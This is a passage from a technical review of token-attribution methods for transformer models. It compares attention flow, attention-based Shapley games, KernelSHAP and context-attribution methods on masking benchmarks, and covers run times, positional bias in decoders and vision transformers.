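Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the flow-based scores of *Generalized Attention Flow* against 13 existing methods, including KernelSHAP. Their main metric is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For n texts and a masking level of k%, it is

$$\text{AOPC}(k)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(p(\hat y\mid x_i)-p(\hat y\mid \tilde x_i^{\,k})\bigr)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\tilde x_i^{\,k}$ is text i with its top k% of tokens masked. They average this over nine levels from 10% to 90%. It is close to comprehensiveness, with more levels and a plain average, and differs from the AOPC in the Grad-SAM experiments, which measured a drop in accuracy. Higher is better here:

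| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, attention × gradient | .427 | .498 | .429 | .439 | .398 |
| Flow, positive gradient | .412 | .491 | .396 | .421 | .366 |
| Flow, attention | .371 | .313 | .398 | .388 | .352 |
| KernelSHAP | .382 | .367 | .385 | .374 | .351 |
| AttCAT | .405 | .371 | .431 | .427 | .387 |
| PartialLRP | .371 | .323 | .443 | .384 | .356 |
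| Raw attention | .348 | .329 | .383 | .353 | .301 |

Gradient-weighted flow does better than KernelSHAP on all five datasets, but on Yelp reviews it does worse than AttCAT and PartialLRP. AttCAT combines token features, gradients and attention, while PartialLRP passes the output score backwards through the network. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors explain the weaker Yelp result, but they didn't test this, for instance by correcting the spelling.

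Gradients account for much of the success. Flow computed from attention alone does worse than KernelSHAP on SST-2 and IMDb, while flow from gradients alone comes within .007 of the best result on IMDb. Flow may also help, since a baseline that multiplies attention by gradients without flow scores only .337 on IMDb. But that baseline may also lack the ReLU, which mattered a lot on IMDb in the Grad-SAM ablation.

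They also masked tokens starting with the lowest-scoring, where a smaller fall is better. Gradient-weighted flow again did best on SST-2, IMDb, Amazon and AG News. The Amazon scores for plain attention flow, .388 and −1.923 in log-odds, look like a copying error because they exactly match its scores from the test that masks the top tokens.

Neither study compares flow with the CLS row of M, because Eggen and colleagues left out flow and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht left out the attention games. It is still unclear whether solving a flow problem improves on reading that row.

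### Run times

For the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured these times:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.12 |
| Attention × gradient, no flow | 1.57 |
| Flow, attention × gradient | 2.31 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.70 |

Flow takes about as long as KernelSHAP here. An attention game should take about as long as the method in the second row, because computing its formula adds almost no time to the two passes.

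These times are probably mostly fixed overhead, because KernelSHAP needs many forward passes but takes only 0.77 seconds longer than the gradient method, which needs one forward and one backward pass. The ratios would change for long texts. With two special tokens added, the sentence has 14 tokens, which gives about 2,350 attention edges over 12 layers. A 512-token review has about 3.1 million, over 1,300 times as many, and the flow solver must handle all of them. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht name the growth in running time as the method's main limitation.

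### Why the two studies rank SHAP differently

SHAP has the best F1 on all three of Eggen and colleagues' larger test sets. In the other benchmark, KernelSHAP is only fifth of the 13 existing methods on SST-2. Both teams used the same fine-tuned BERT model for that dataset, so the model can't be the cause. (For IMDb and AG News they used different ones.)

The most likely reason is the number of samples. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran KernelSHAP with Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, and don't report how many samples they drew. The default in Captum's source code is 25, although the documentation for *KernelShap* gives both 25 and 50. For a 300-token review, 25 samples give the regression only 25 equations for 300 unknown scores, so countless sets of scores fit equally well. If Azarkhalili and Libbrecht kept the default, the benchmark mostly measured estimation error. Eggen and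 colleagues don't report how many samples they used for SHAP either, although on short sentences their SHAP scores performed as well as exact values.

The removal rule may also differ. Captum replaces a missing input with zero unless the user supplies a baseline. Token 0 in BERT's standard vocabulary is the padding token, so with default settings KernelSHAP would compute Shapley values for a game in which padding replaces missing tokens, while the metric measured the effect of replacing them with mask tokens.

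"SHAP" in the other study could also refer to more than one game, because Eggen and colleagues cite the original SHAP paper without naming the estimator. If they used the library's usual method for text, SHAP returned Owen values, which depend on how it groups the tokens. According to the SHAP documentation, the library's text masker also has a setting that merges several mask tokens into one, which would produce a different input from the one the metrics use.

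Differences between metrics also matter, but they don't seem to explain everything. SHAP was strong on sufficiency in the first study. The second study used a similar test, masking tokens from the lowest score up, but there KernelSHAP scored .197 on SST-2, worse than raw attention at .184. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead masked the top tokens and measured the F1 of the predictions, KernelSHAP had the best result on SST-2, .53 against .54 for gradient-weighted flow (lower is better). The order of two methods can therefore change with the metric even within one study.

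A follow-up from the same group gives further reason to doubt the low ranking. In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) rank tokens by running PageRank, Google's algorithm for web pages, on a graph of gradient-weighted attention. Their main results repeat the earlier KernelSHAP scores to the last digit. But in a separate test on 2,000 IMDb reviews with ModernBERT, a newer model that accepts longer texts, KernelSHAP was a close second, with a mean AOPC of .386 against .398 for their method. The gap was .005 in the group of shortest reviews and .020 in the group that included the longest. Using a fixed number of samples would produce a widening gap like this, although AttCAT, which doesn't sample, lost even more on long reviews.

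*PR-XAI* leaves gradient-weighted flow out of its tables. The shared baselines have identical scores in both papers, so we can compare the two methods across papers. Flow is better on SST-2 (.427 to .412) and far better on IMDb (.498 to .380), while PageRank is ahead by .004 to .008 on the other three datasets.

### What a masking test measures

Masking produces texts of a kind that rarely or never appeared in the classifier's training data. When half the words in a review are mask tokens, the probability may fall because the input is unusual, regardless of which words are missing. AOPC uses up to 90% masking. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states a formal condition of faithfulness under which a masking test is valid only if the model was trained on masked contexts. Tests on ordinary fine-tuned classifiers do not meet this condition.

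The same condition counts against SHAP, which also computes its scores from masked inputs. Attention games avoid masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises a separate objection to gradient methods, which is that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a person who asks what a word contributed usually has a large change in mind, such as removing the word.

SHAP has an advantage when the metric uses the same masking. In Eggen and colleagues' experiment, the exact Shapley values average the model's responses to mask tokens, and all three metrics also measure its responses to mask tokens. If the model treats a mask beside "not" as a negative signal, that effect is included in both the Shapley values and the test, whether or not it occurs in ordinary text. An attention game computed from the unmasked text can't include this effect, which makes the CLS game's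 results more impressive. However, SHAP's advantage is legitimate for a user who wants to know how the model behaves under masking.

A different removal rule for the test would reduce the overlap. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) removes tokens by blocking all attention to them, so it adds no mask tokens. It also removes at most 20% of the tokens, which keeps the texts closer to the original. The removal rule can determine whether an attention-based ranking beats random tokens, as it did for Llama-3.2 in the *ICE* experiments.

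Masking curves can also contradict direct comparisons with reference scores. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on SST and IMDb and computed leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time. They measured how well other methods' scores correlated with these. They also ran a masking test, removing tokens once from lowest score to highest and once from highest to lowest, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap is better.

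| Scores | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDb correlation | IMDb gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |

AttnLRP and CP-LRP both pass the output score backwards through the network, but CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants. On SST, AttnLRP does better on the masking test, while CP-LRP is much closer to the leave-one-out scores. The leave-one-out scores do worse than both methods on the masking test, and on IMDb their gap is only about half as large. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one token, while the masking test removes many at once, so the true effects of single removals needn't produce the best curve. The same applies to Shapley values. You et al. also acknowledge that hiding tokens to compute their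 reference scores may shift the input distribution.

*PR-XAI* includes a test that needs no masking. Azarkhalili and colleagues added neutral sentences before and after IMDb reviews and checked whether the top-ranked tokens still came from the original review. With 100 to 200 added tokens on each side, the score for the top 10% was .71 for their method, .67 for KernelSHAP and .61 for raw attention. The test detects methods that rank the added text highly, but a method could still score well by always choosing the same irrelevant words from the review.

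Checking whether the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline is less useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this test but notes that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially. Attention scores fail the test before rescaling, but any scores with a non-zero total, even random ones, pass after it.

### A test protocol

To measure proxy error itself, we need exact Shapley values of the model game as the reference. Eggen and colleagues had already computed them for their short sentences, but they report no correlation with the attention scores. The following protocol would fill that gap:

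1. Select a few hundred texts of at most 15 tokens. Run the model on every coalition, subtract the fully masked output and compute exact Shapley values. At 1,000 runs per second, 200 texts of 15 tokens take about 1.8 hours.
2. Use the same target everywhere. If M contains gradients of the difference between two logits, let v(S) be that difference too. Otherwise, the sigmoid adds redundancy that has nothing to do with attention.
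3. Compute the attention scores with the exact formulas, keeping the diagonal in every coalition or dropping it everywhere.
4. For each text, compute the rank correlation between the attention scores and the exact values, keeping their signs. Report the average over texts with a confidence interval.
5. Score the controls in the same way: row sums of M, column sums of M, the classification token's row and random numbers.
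6. Run KernelSHAP on the same texts with increasing numbers of samples and several random seeds, and find where its average correlation overtakes that of the attention game.

Rank correlation ignores the difference in units. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between token i's two ranks. Suppose the exact values of three tokens are .40, .05 and .30, and the mutual game gives them .385, .155 and .530. The first and third tokens swap ranks, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2/24 = .5. Identical rankings give 1, and random scores average 0.

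The row and column sums are the most important controls. When the mutual game keeps the diagonal, its scores are the average of the row and column sums, so we can test whether the average beats both. If column sums alone do as well, the coalition game offers no improvement over adding up each column. We should compare against the classification token's row just as carefully, because it is the strongest attention method in the published results.

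The last step finds where the curves cross because that point shows how many model runs sampling needs to beat the attention game. A test at equal compute would be unfair to sampling. A backward pass takes one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, so an attention game takes as much as two or three model runs, which is too few for KernelSHAP to fit a 15-token text at all. Time measurements should exclude loading the model and cover texts of several lengths.

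The coalition values are already in memory, so the same experiment can show where the proxy fails. If the correlation is much lower on texts with many strongly negative interactions in the model game, redundancy probably accounts for much of the proxy error.

Masking tests are still necessary for long texts because exact values aren't available. These tests should use at least two removal rules, rank SHAP scores by signed value, state the number of model runs, and report comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately. Using a model fine-tuned on randomly masked texts would make the tests more valid, provided that every method is applied to the fine-tuned model.

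### Choosing a method

Exact Shapley values of the model game are practical to compute for texts of up to about 15 tokens, so there is little reason to approximate them. For longer texts, a sampled estimate is better when the explanation has to support a claim about what the model would do without certain words, or when evidence against the prediction matters. Sampling is also the only option for these texts if the model's interface returns only predictions, since attention games need access to weights and gradients.

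The CLS game is the better choice for many long texts and little time, for example when highlighting likely evidence in thousands of reviews or finding candidates for closer study. It is preferable to the mutual and maximum games on the published results, and it is the simplest of the three. Its scores are better described as gradient-weighted attention than as Shapley values. The mutual game makes sense for studying how information is exchanged between words, but the pair weights are then more informative than the scores.

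Gradient-weighted flow suits short texts where indirect routes through the layers matter. It did well in masking tests, but it takes about as long as a small KernelSHAP run even on one sentence, and its running time grows quickly with text length.

The two approaches can also be combined. A user can take the 12 highest-scoring tokens from the CLS game, keep all other tokens visible and compute exact Shapley values for those 12 with 4,096 model runs, which takes about four seconds at 1,000 runs per second. These values describe the model's real output and account for any redundancy among the 12. However, tokens that the CLS game overlooks are still left out, and one of the 12 will score too low if an always-visible token repeats its evidence.

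## Applying the method to generative models and images

Eggen and colleagues tested their attention games only on BERT classifiers. They expected the games to work on images too, but reported no image results. The method needs larger changes for models that generate text, because these models have no classification token, generate many output tokens, and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

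### Attention in one direction

Most generative language models are decoders. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the later token of a pair can attend to the earlier one but not the reverse. If i comes after j, then $M_{ji}=0$ and

$$M_{ij}+M_{ji}=\max(M_{ij},M_{ji})=M_{ij}$$

The mutual and maximum games therefore have the same coalition values and the same Shapley values.

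A generative model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position, so that position's row of M replaces the CLS row. The last position may hold an ordinary word instead of a special token like CLS. In "my profession is", for example, the model predicts the next word from the vector at "is". The residual connection carries "is" to the output without passing through attention, so the entry for "is" in M can understate the word's influence. In a chat model, the last position usually holds a formatting token, which the user can leave out of the players.

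The mask also gives early tokens an advantage. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over every token it can see:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\ 1/2&1/2&0&0\\ 1/3&1/3&1/3&0\\ 1/4&1/4&1/4&1/4\end{pmatrix}$$

The table gives several scores for this matrix, all computed without gradients. The mutual game keeps the matrix's diagonal entries. The last two columns show attention rollout from the fourth position back through three identical layers, first with attention alone and then with the half-and-half residual correction.

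| Token | Attention received | Mutual game | Last row | Three layers, attention only | Three layers, with residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.083 | 1.542 | .25 | .72 | .38 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.042 | .25 | .20 | .22 |
| 3 | .583 | .792 | .25 | .06 | .16 |
| 4 | .250 | .625 | .25 | .02 | .24 |

The first token receives over eight times as much attention as the fourth, although the head weights all available tokens equally. This is because all four positions can attend to token 1, but only the fourth can attend to token 4. The mutual game reduces the imbalance because it also counts the attention a token gives, which totals 1 for every token. The last row has no imbalance, which is a reason to prefer it in a decoder.

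### Correcting for position

Metzger and colleagues also correct attention flow in decoders for position. They describe the bias as favouring later tokens, which have more incoming edges, although with equal attention weights the flow is larger for earlier tokens. They proposed a condition called positional independence: if every permitted attention weight equals c, every token should have a flow of c to the position that predicts the next token. To achieve this, they divide the flow from token m, when the model predicts token n, by

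$$1+(O-(n-m))-m$$

where O is the number of tokens. But m cancels, which leaves 1 + O − n. This divisor is the same for every token, so it can't correct a difference between them.

Dividing by n − m meets the condition in a network of two or more layers. Token m can reach the target through n − m positions, each of which can pass on c, so its flow is (n − m)c. It also works for the uniform matrix above. When the model predicts the fifth token, the four flows are 1, .75, .50 and .25, and dividing them by 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives .25 each. The divisor overcorrects when the network includes residual connections. With two layers and the half-and-half rule, the first token would score .125 and the fourth .625.

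Metzger and colleagues found that the first token contributed most to the flow in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, whatever the input. They suggested that DialoGPT might benefit from this because many Reddit comments are very short. But if their code uses the divisor printed in their paper, part of the pattern comes from the flow calculation.

Some of the advantage could still be real. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in an attention-only causal network with bounded weights, the cumulative attention of every position converges on the first token as layers are added. Real models don't collapse in this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to residual connections, which keep information at its own position and so favour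 recent tokens. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens add to this bias. The result is often a U-shape, with more influence at both ends than in the middle, as in the last column of the table.

Herasimchyk and colleagues replace the fixed half-and-half rule with a separate mixing weight for each layer, which they estimate from the forward pass. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their predicted profiles were an average distance of 0.09 from the measured influence of input tokens, compared with 0.62 for attention alone. In theory, residuals don't always prevent the collapse onto the first token, which still happens at infinite depth if every layer mixes in the same positive share of attention.

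A correction that makes all positions equal would therefore remove some true influence along with the artefact. A more informative check is to move a passage elsewhere in the prompt and recompute the scores. If its attention score changes but the effect of removing it doesn't, the change comes from the method.

### Explaining a whole answer

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The user can run the model once over the prompt and the finished answer, take the summed log-probability as the target and backpropagate once. The last-row game then adds the rows of all positions that predict an answer token.

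A single backward pass lets effects on different answer tokens cancel before ReLU. If the gradient with respect to the attention between two prompt tokens is 0.3 for one answer token's log-probability and −0.2 for another's, the combined gradient is 0.1. With a separate backward pass for each answer token, ReLU keeps the 0.3 and drops the −0.2. Separate passes take longer but also show which part of the answer each prompt token supports.

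The user must also decide how to treat the earlier parts of the answer. If a model writes "21 yards" in its first sentence and repeats the figure in its second, it may be copying from its own text the second time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain each sentence separately and treat everything before it as input, including any intermediate thoughts the model writes before responding. A passage that the model has already copied into its thoughts may then have little effect on the response, even though the information came from that passage. Measuring the passage's total effect requires including the thoughts in the text being explained.

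### Memory for long inputs

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, has 1,024 attention matrices. Storing them at two bytes per entry takes about 2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 131 gigabytes for 8,000, and storing their gradients doubles this. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full matrices.

The last-row game needs only the attention rows that predict the answer. For an 8,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, these rows take up about 1.6 gigabytes. When the attention code does not save them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues recompute such rows from the model's saved hidden states.

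The gradients don't have to be stored as full matrices either, because $G_{ij}=\delta_i\cdot u_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output for token i and $u_j$ is the value vector of token j (see the section on building the matrix). A program can save these vectors along with the queries and keys, rebuild a few rows of attention and gradients at a time, and add the rectified products to running row and column sums. Each token's mutual-game score, with the diagonal kept, is half the total of its row and column sums. Memory for the game then grows linearly with text length, although computation still grows quadratically.

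### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, the method by which Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn one coefficient per head, avoids gradients when it explains a new text. For a source s, which may be a token or a sentence, and an answer Y, its score is

$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\sum_{j\in s}A^{\ell h}_{tj}$$

where $A^{\ell h}_{tj}$ is the attention to source token j from the position that predicts answer token t. The coefficient of head h in layer ℓ is $\theta_{\ell h}$. A set of sources is worth the sum of its members' scores, so this is an additive game, and the scores are its Shapley values. It resembles the last-row game, with learned coefficients in place of gradients.

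To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove each source with probability ½ by blocking attention to it, and record the probability of the original answer. They then choose the coefficients whose predictions correlate best with the measured effects. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. A method that runs the model 32 times for each new text would reach that total after 2,000 texts, and one that runs it 256 times would reach it after 250 texts.

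AT2 was tested on four sets of summarization and question-answering tasks and two sets of reasoning tasks, with 400 examples from each. One metric was the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities when sources are removed at random. AT2 performed about as well as methods that rerun the model for every text, even when its coefficients were learned from a general set of instructions instead of the task itself. Coefficients learned on tokens also worked for sentences.

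For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA questions, AT2 took less than half the time of a forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. Using its scores to discard less important passages improved the model's answers. The experiments don't show whether learned coefficients work better than the matrix M, because the gradient baseline used the size of each token's gradient and left out attention.

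### A game based on nearest neighbours

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's answer and defines a game whose players are the context tokens. For each context token, the method stores a vector that represents the words before it. To explain an answer token, it compares these vectors with the vector for the text before that answer token. A coalition is worth 1 if its K most similar members vote for the right answer token and 0 otherwise. The game involves neither attention weights nor further runs of the model.

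Xiao and colleagues set K to 1 in all their experiments, so only the most similar member counts. In that case, the exact values follow from a short recursion. Number the N context tokens from most to least similar, and let $a_j$ be 1 if token j is identical to the answer token and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\phi_N=\frac{a_N}{N},\qquad \phi_j=\phi_{j+1}+\frac{a_j-a_{j+1}}{j}$$

Suppose the answer token is "21" and the three context tokens, in order of similarity, are "21", "27" and another "21". Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1. The "27" gets a negative score because it outvotes the second "21" whenever the first is absent. For larger K, the number of steps in an exact calculation grows in proportion to N², so the researchers save time by scoring only the 10 nearest tokens. Because Shapley values are linear, the researchers can add the scores over all tokens of an answer.

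The table compares TokenShapley with a method that looks for similar hidden states and with ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences and fits a regression to the effects. ContextCite used 64 removals per text. The first, second and fourth rows are for Llama-3.

| Test | TokenShapley | Hidden-state similarity | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, accuracy | 92.5% | 83.9% | – |
| Verifiability-Granular, accuracy | 82.2% | 70.8% | – |
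| Natural Questions, F1 for five sentences | .417 | .178 | .405 |
| CNN/DailyMail, fall in log-probability | 1.01 | 0.72 | 1.38 |

TokenShapley does best when tested against human-labelled evidence, and falls behind ContextCite when the test removes sentences and measures the effect on the model. We'd expect this because its game scores matches between context and answer tokens, which can locate a source that supports the answer without showing that the model used it. The method also depends on exact matches. If the context contains "doctor" and the answer contains "physician", every coalition has zero value for that word, so every score for it is zero.

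### When the model already knows the answer

Removal tests measure how much the model depends on a passage, which can be very little even when the passage supports the answer well. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the right answer from .30 to .95. If the passage is the only player and the baseline is subtracted, its Shapley value is .65. If the model then learns the same fact in training, the probability might be .90 without the passage and still .95 with it, so the Shapley value falls to .05.

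In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (July 2026) tested four methods under these conditions: ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores, and TracLLM, which repeatedly splits the context and keeps the highest-scoring parts. They wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each context combined three passages from a training corpus with three from a held-out corpus. After they fine-tuned the models on the training corpus, accuracy without context rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

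Their task score combines two shares of the accuracy that the full context adds: the share that the top k passages recover alone and the share that disappears when those passages are removed. The score is the square root of the product of the two. A second measure, ranking consistency, compares the order of passages before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the LDS from a separate test on HotpotQA:

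| Method | Task score, k = 3 | Ranking consistency | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | .49 | .39 | .87 |
| TokenShapley | .53 | .42 | .12 |
| AttriBoT | .42 | .34 | .85 |
| TracLLM | .65 | .34 | .81 |

TokenShapley ranks second on the task score but is far behind on LDS. Methods that fit or measure changes in probability have an advantage on LDS, while the task score depends only on whether answers are right or wrong. Trinh and colleagues also implemented TokenShapley with final-layer states and cosine distance, which differs from the original and could have affected its results.

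Ranking consistency was only .34 to .56 across all three models. Fine-tuning produces a different model, and a method that measures dependence on the context should give different scores when that dependence changes. The low consistency is therefore a problem mainly for users who read a low score as a sign that a passage is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues instead treat it as a failure because they hold that a passage contributes the same knowledge whether or not the model has already learned it.

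Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to predict which corpus each passage came from. The best result was 52% correct, while random guessing would get 50%. These methods don't output source labels, so they had to add a rule for converting scores to labels. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the failure, because in a separate analysis of the two 8B models, no cut-off separated the sources much better than chance. But a model may use or ignore passages from either corpus, so even an accurate measure of influence could fail this test.

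The task scores for LLaMA3-8B are less reliable. For every method except TokenShapley, the recovered and lost shares are multiples of one eighth, up to rounding, which could happen if the full context added only a few correct answers. The study reports no confidence intervals. It didn't include AT2 or an attention game, so it is unknown whether their scores would change less when the model has learned the answer.

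### Images

Vision transformers such as the one Eggen and colleagues used have a classification token and no causal mask, so all three attention games apply without changes. With 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the patch rows and columns of M contain 196² = 38,416 entries. Computing every row and column sum requires about 77,000 additions, which take well under a millisecond.

Building M takes more computation. The model has 144 heads, and each attention matrix has 197 rows and columns, including the classification token, so there are about 5.6 million products of attention and gradient. A forward pass takes far more computation, roughly 17 billion multiplications. Halving the side of each patch would give 784 patches and increase the number of entries in M 16-fold, to 614,656, but the exact formula would still be practical.

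Accuracy is a greater concern than computation time. In a separate experiment on this model, Eggen and colleagues measured how strongly the class logit responded to a visual concept, such as stripes, at each patch position. In early layers, the response varied greatly by position, although the classification token attended almost evenly to all patches. In deeper layers, the response became more even, although the token's attention became selective. They suspect that self-attention spreads information about the concept to patches that don't show it. If so, a patch of grass may receive high attention in a late layer because of a zebra beside it, and M would still credit the grass.

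A small experiment could measure this error. It would divide the image into 16 blocks, each three or four patches on a side, and run the model on all 65,536 combinations of visible blocks. These runs would give the blocks' exact Shapley values in the model game and take about 66 seconds per image at 1,000 runs per second. With the diagonal kept, a block's mutual-game score is the sum of its patches' scores, so the two sets of values are directly comparable.
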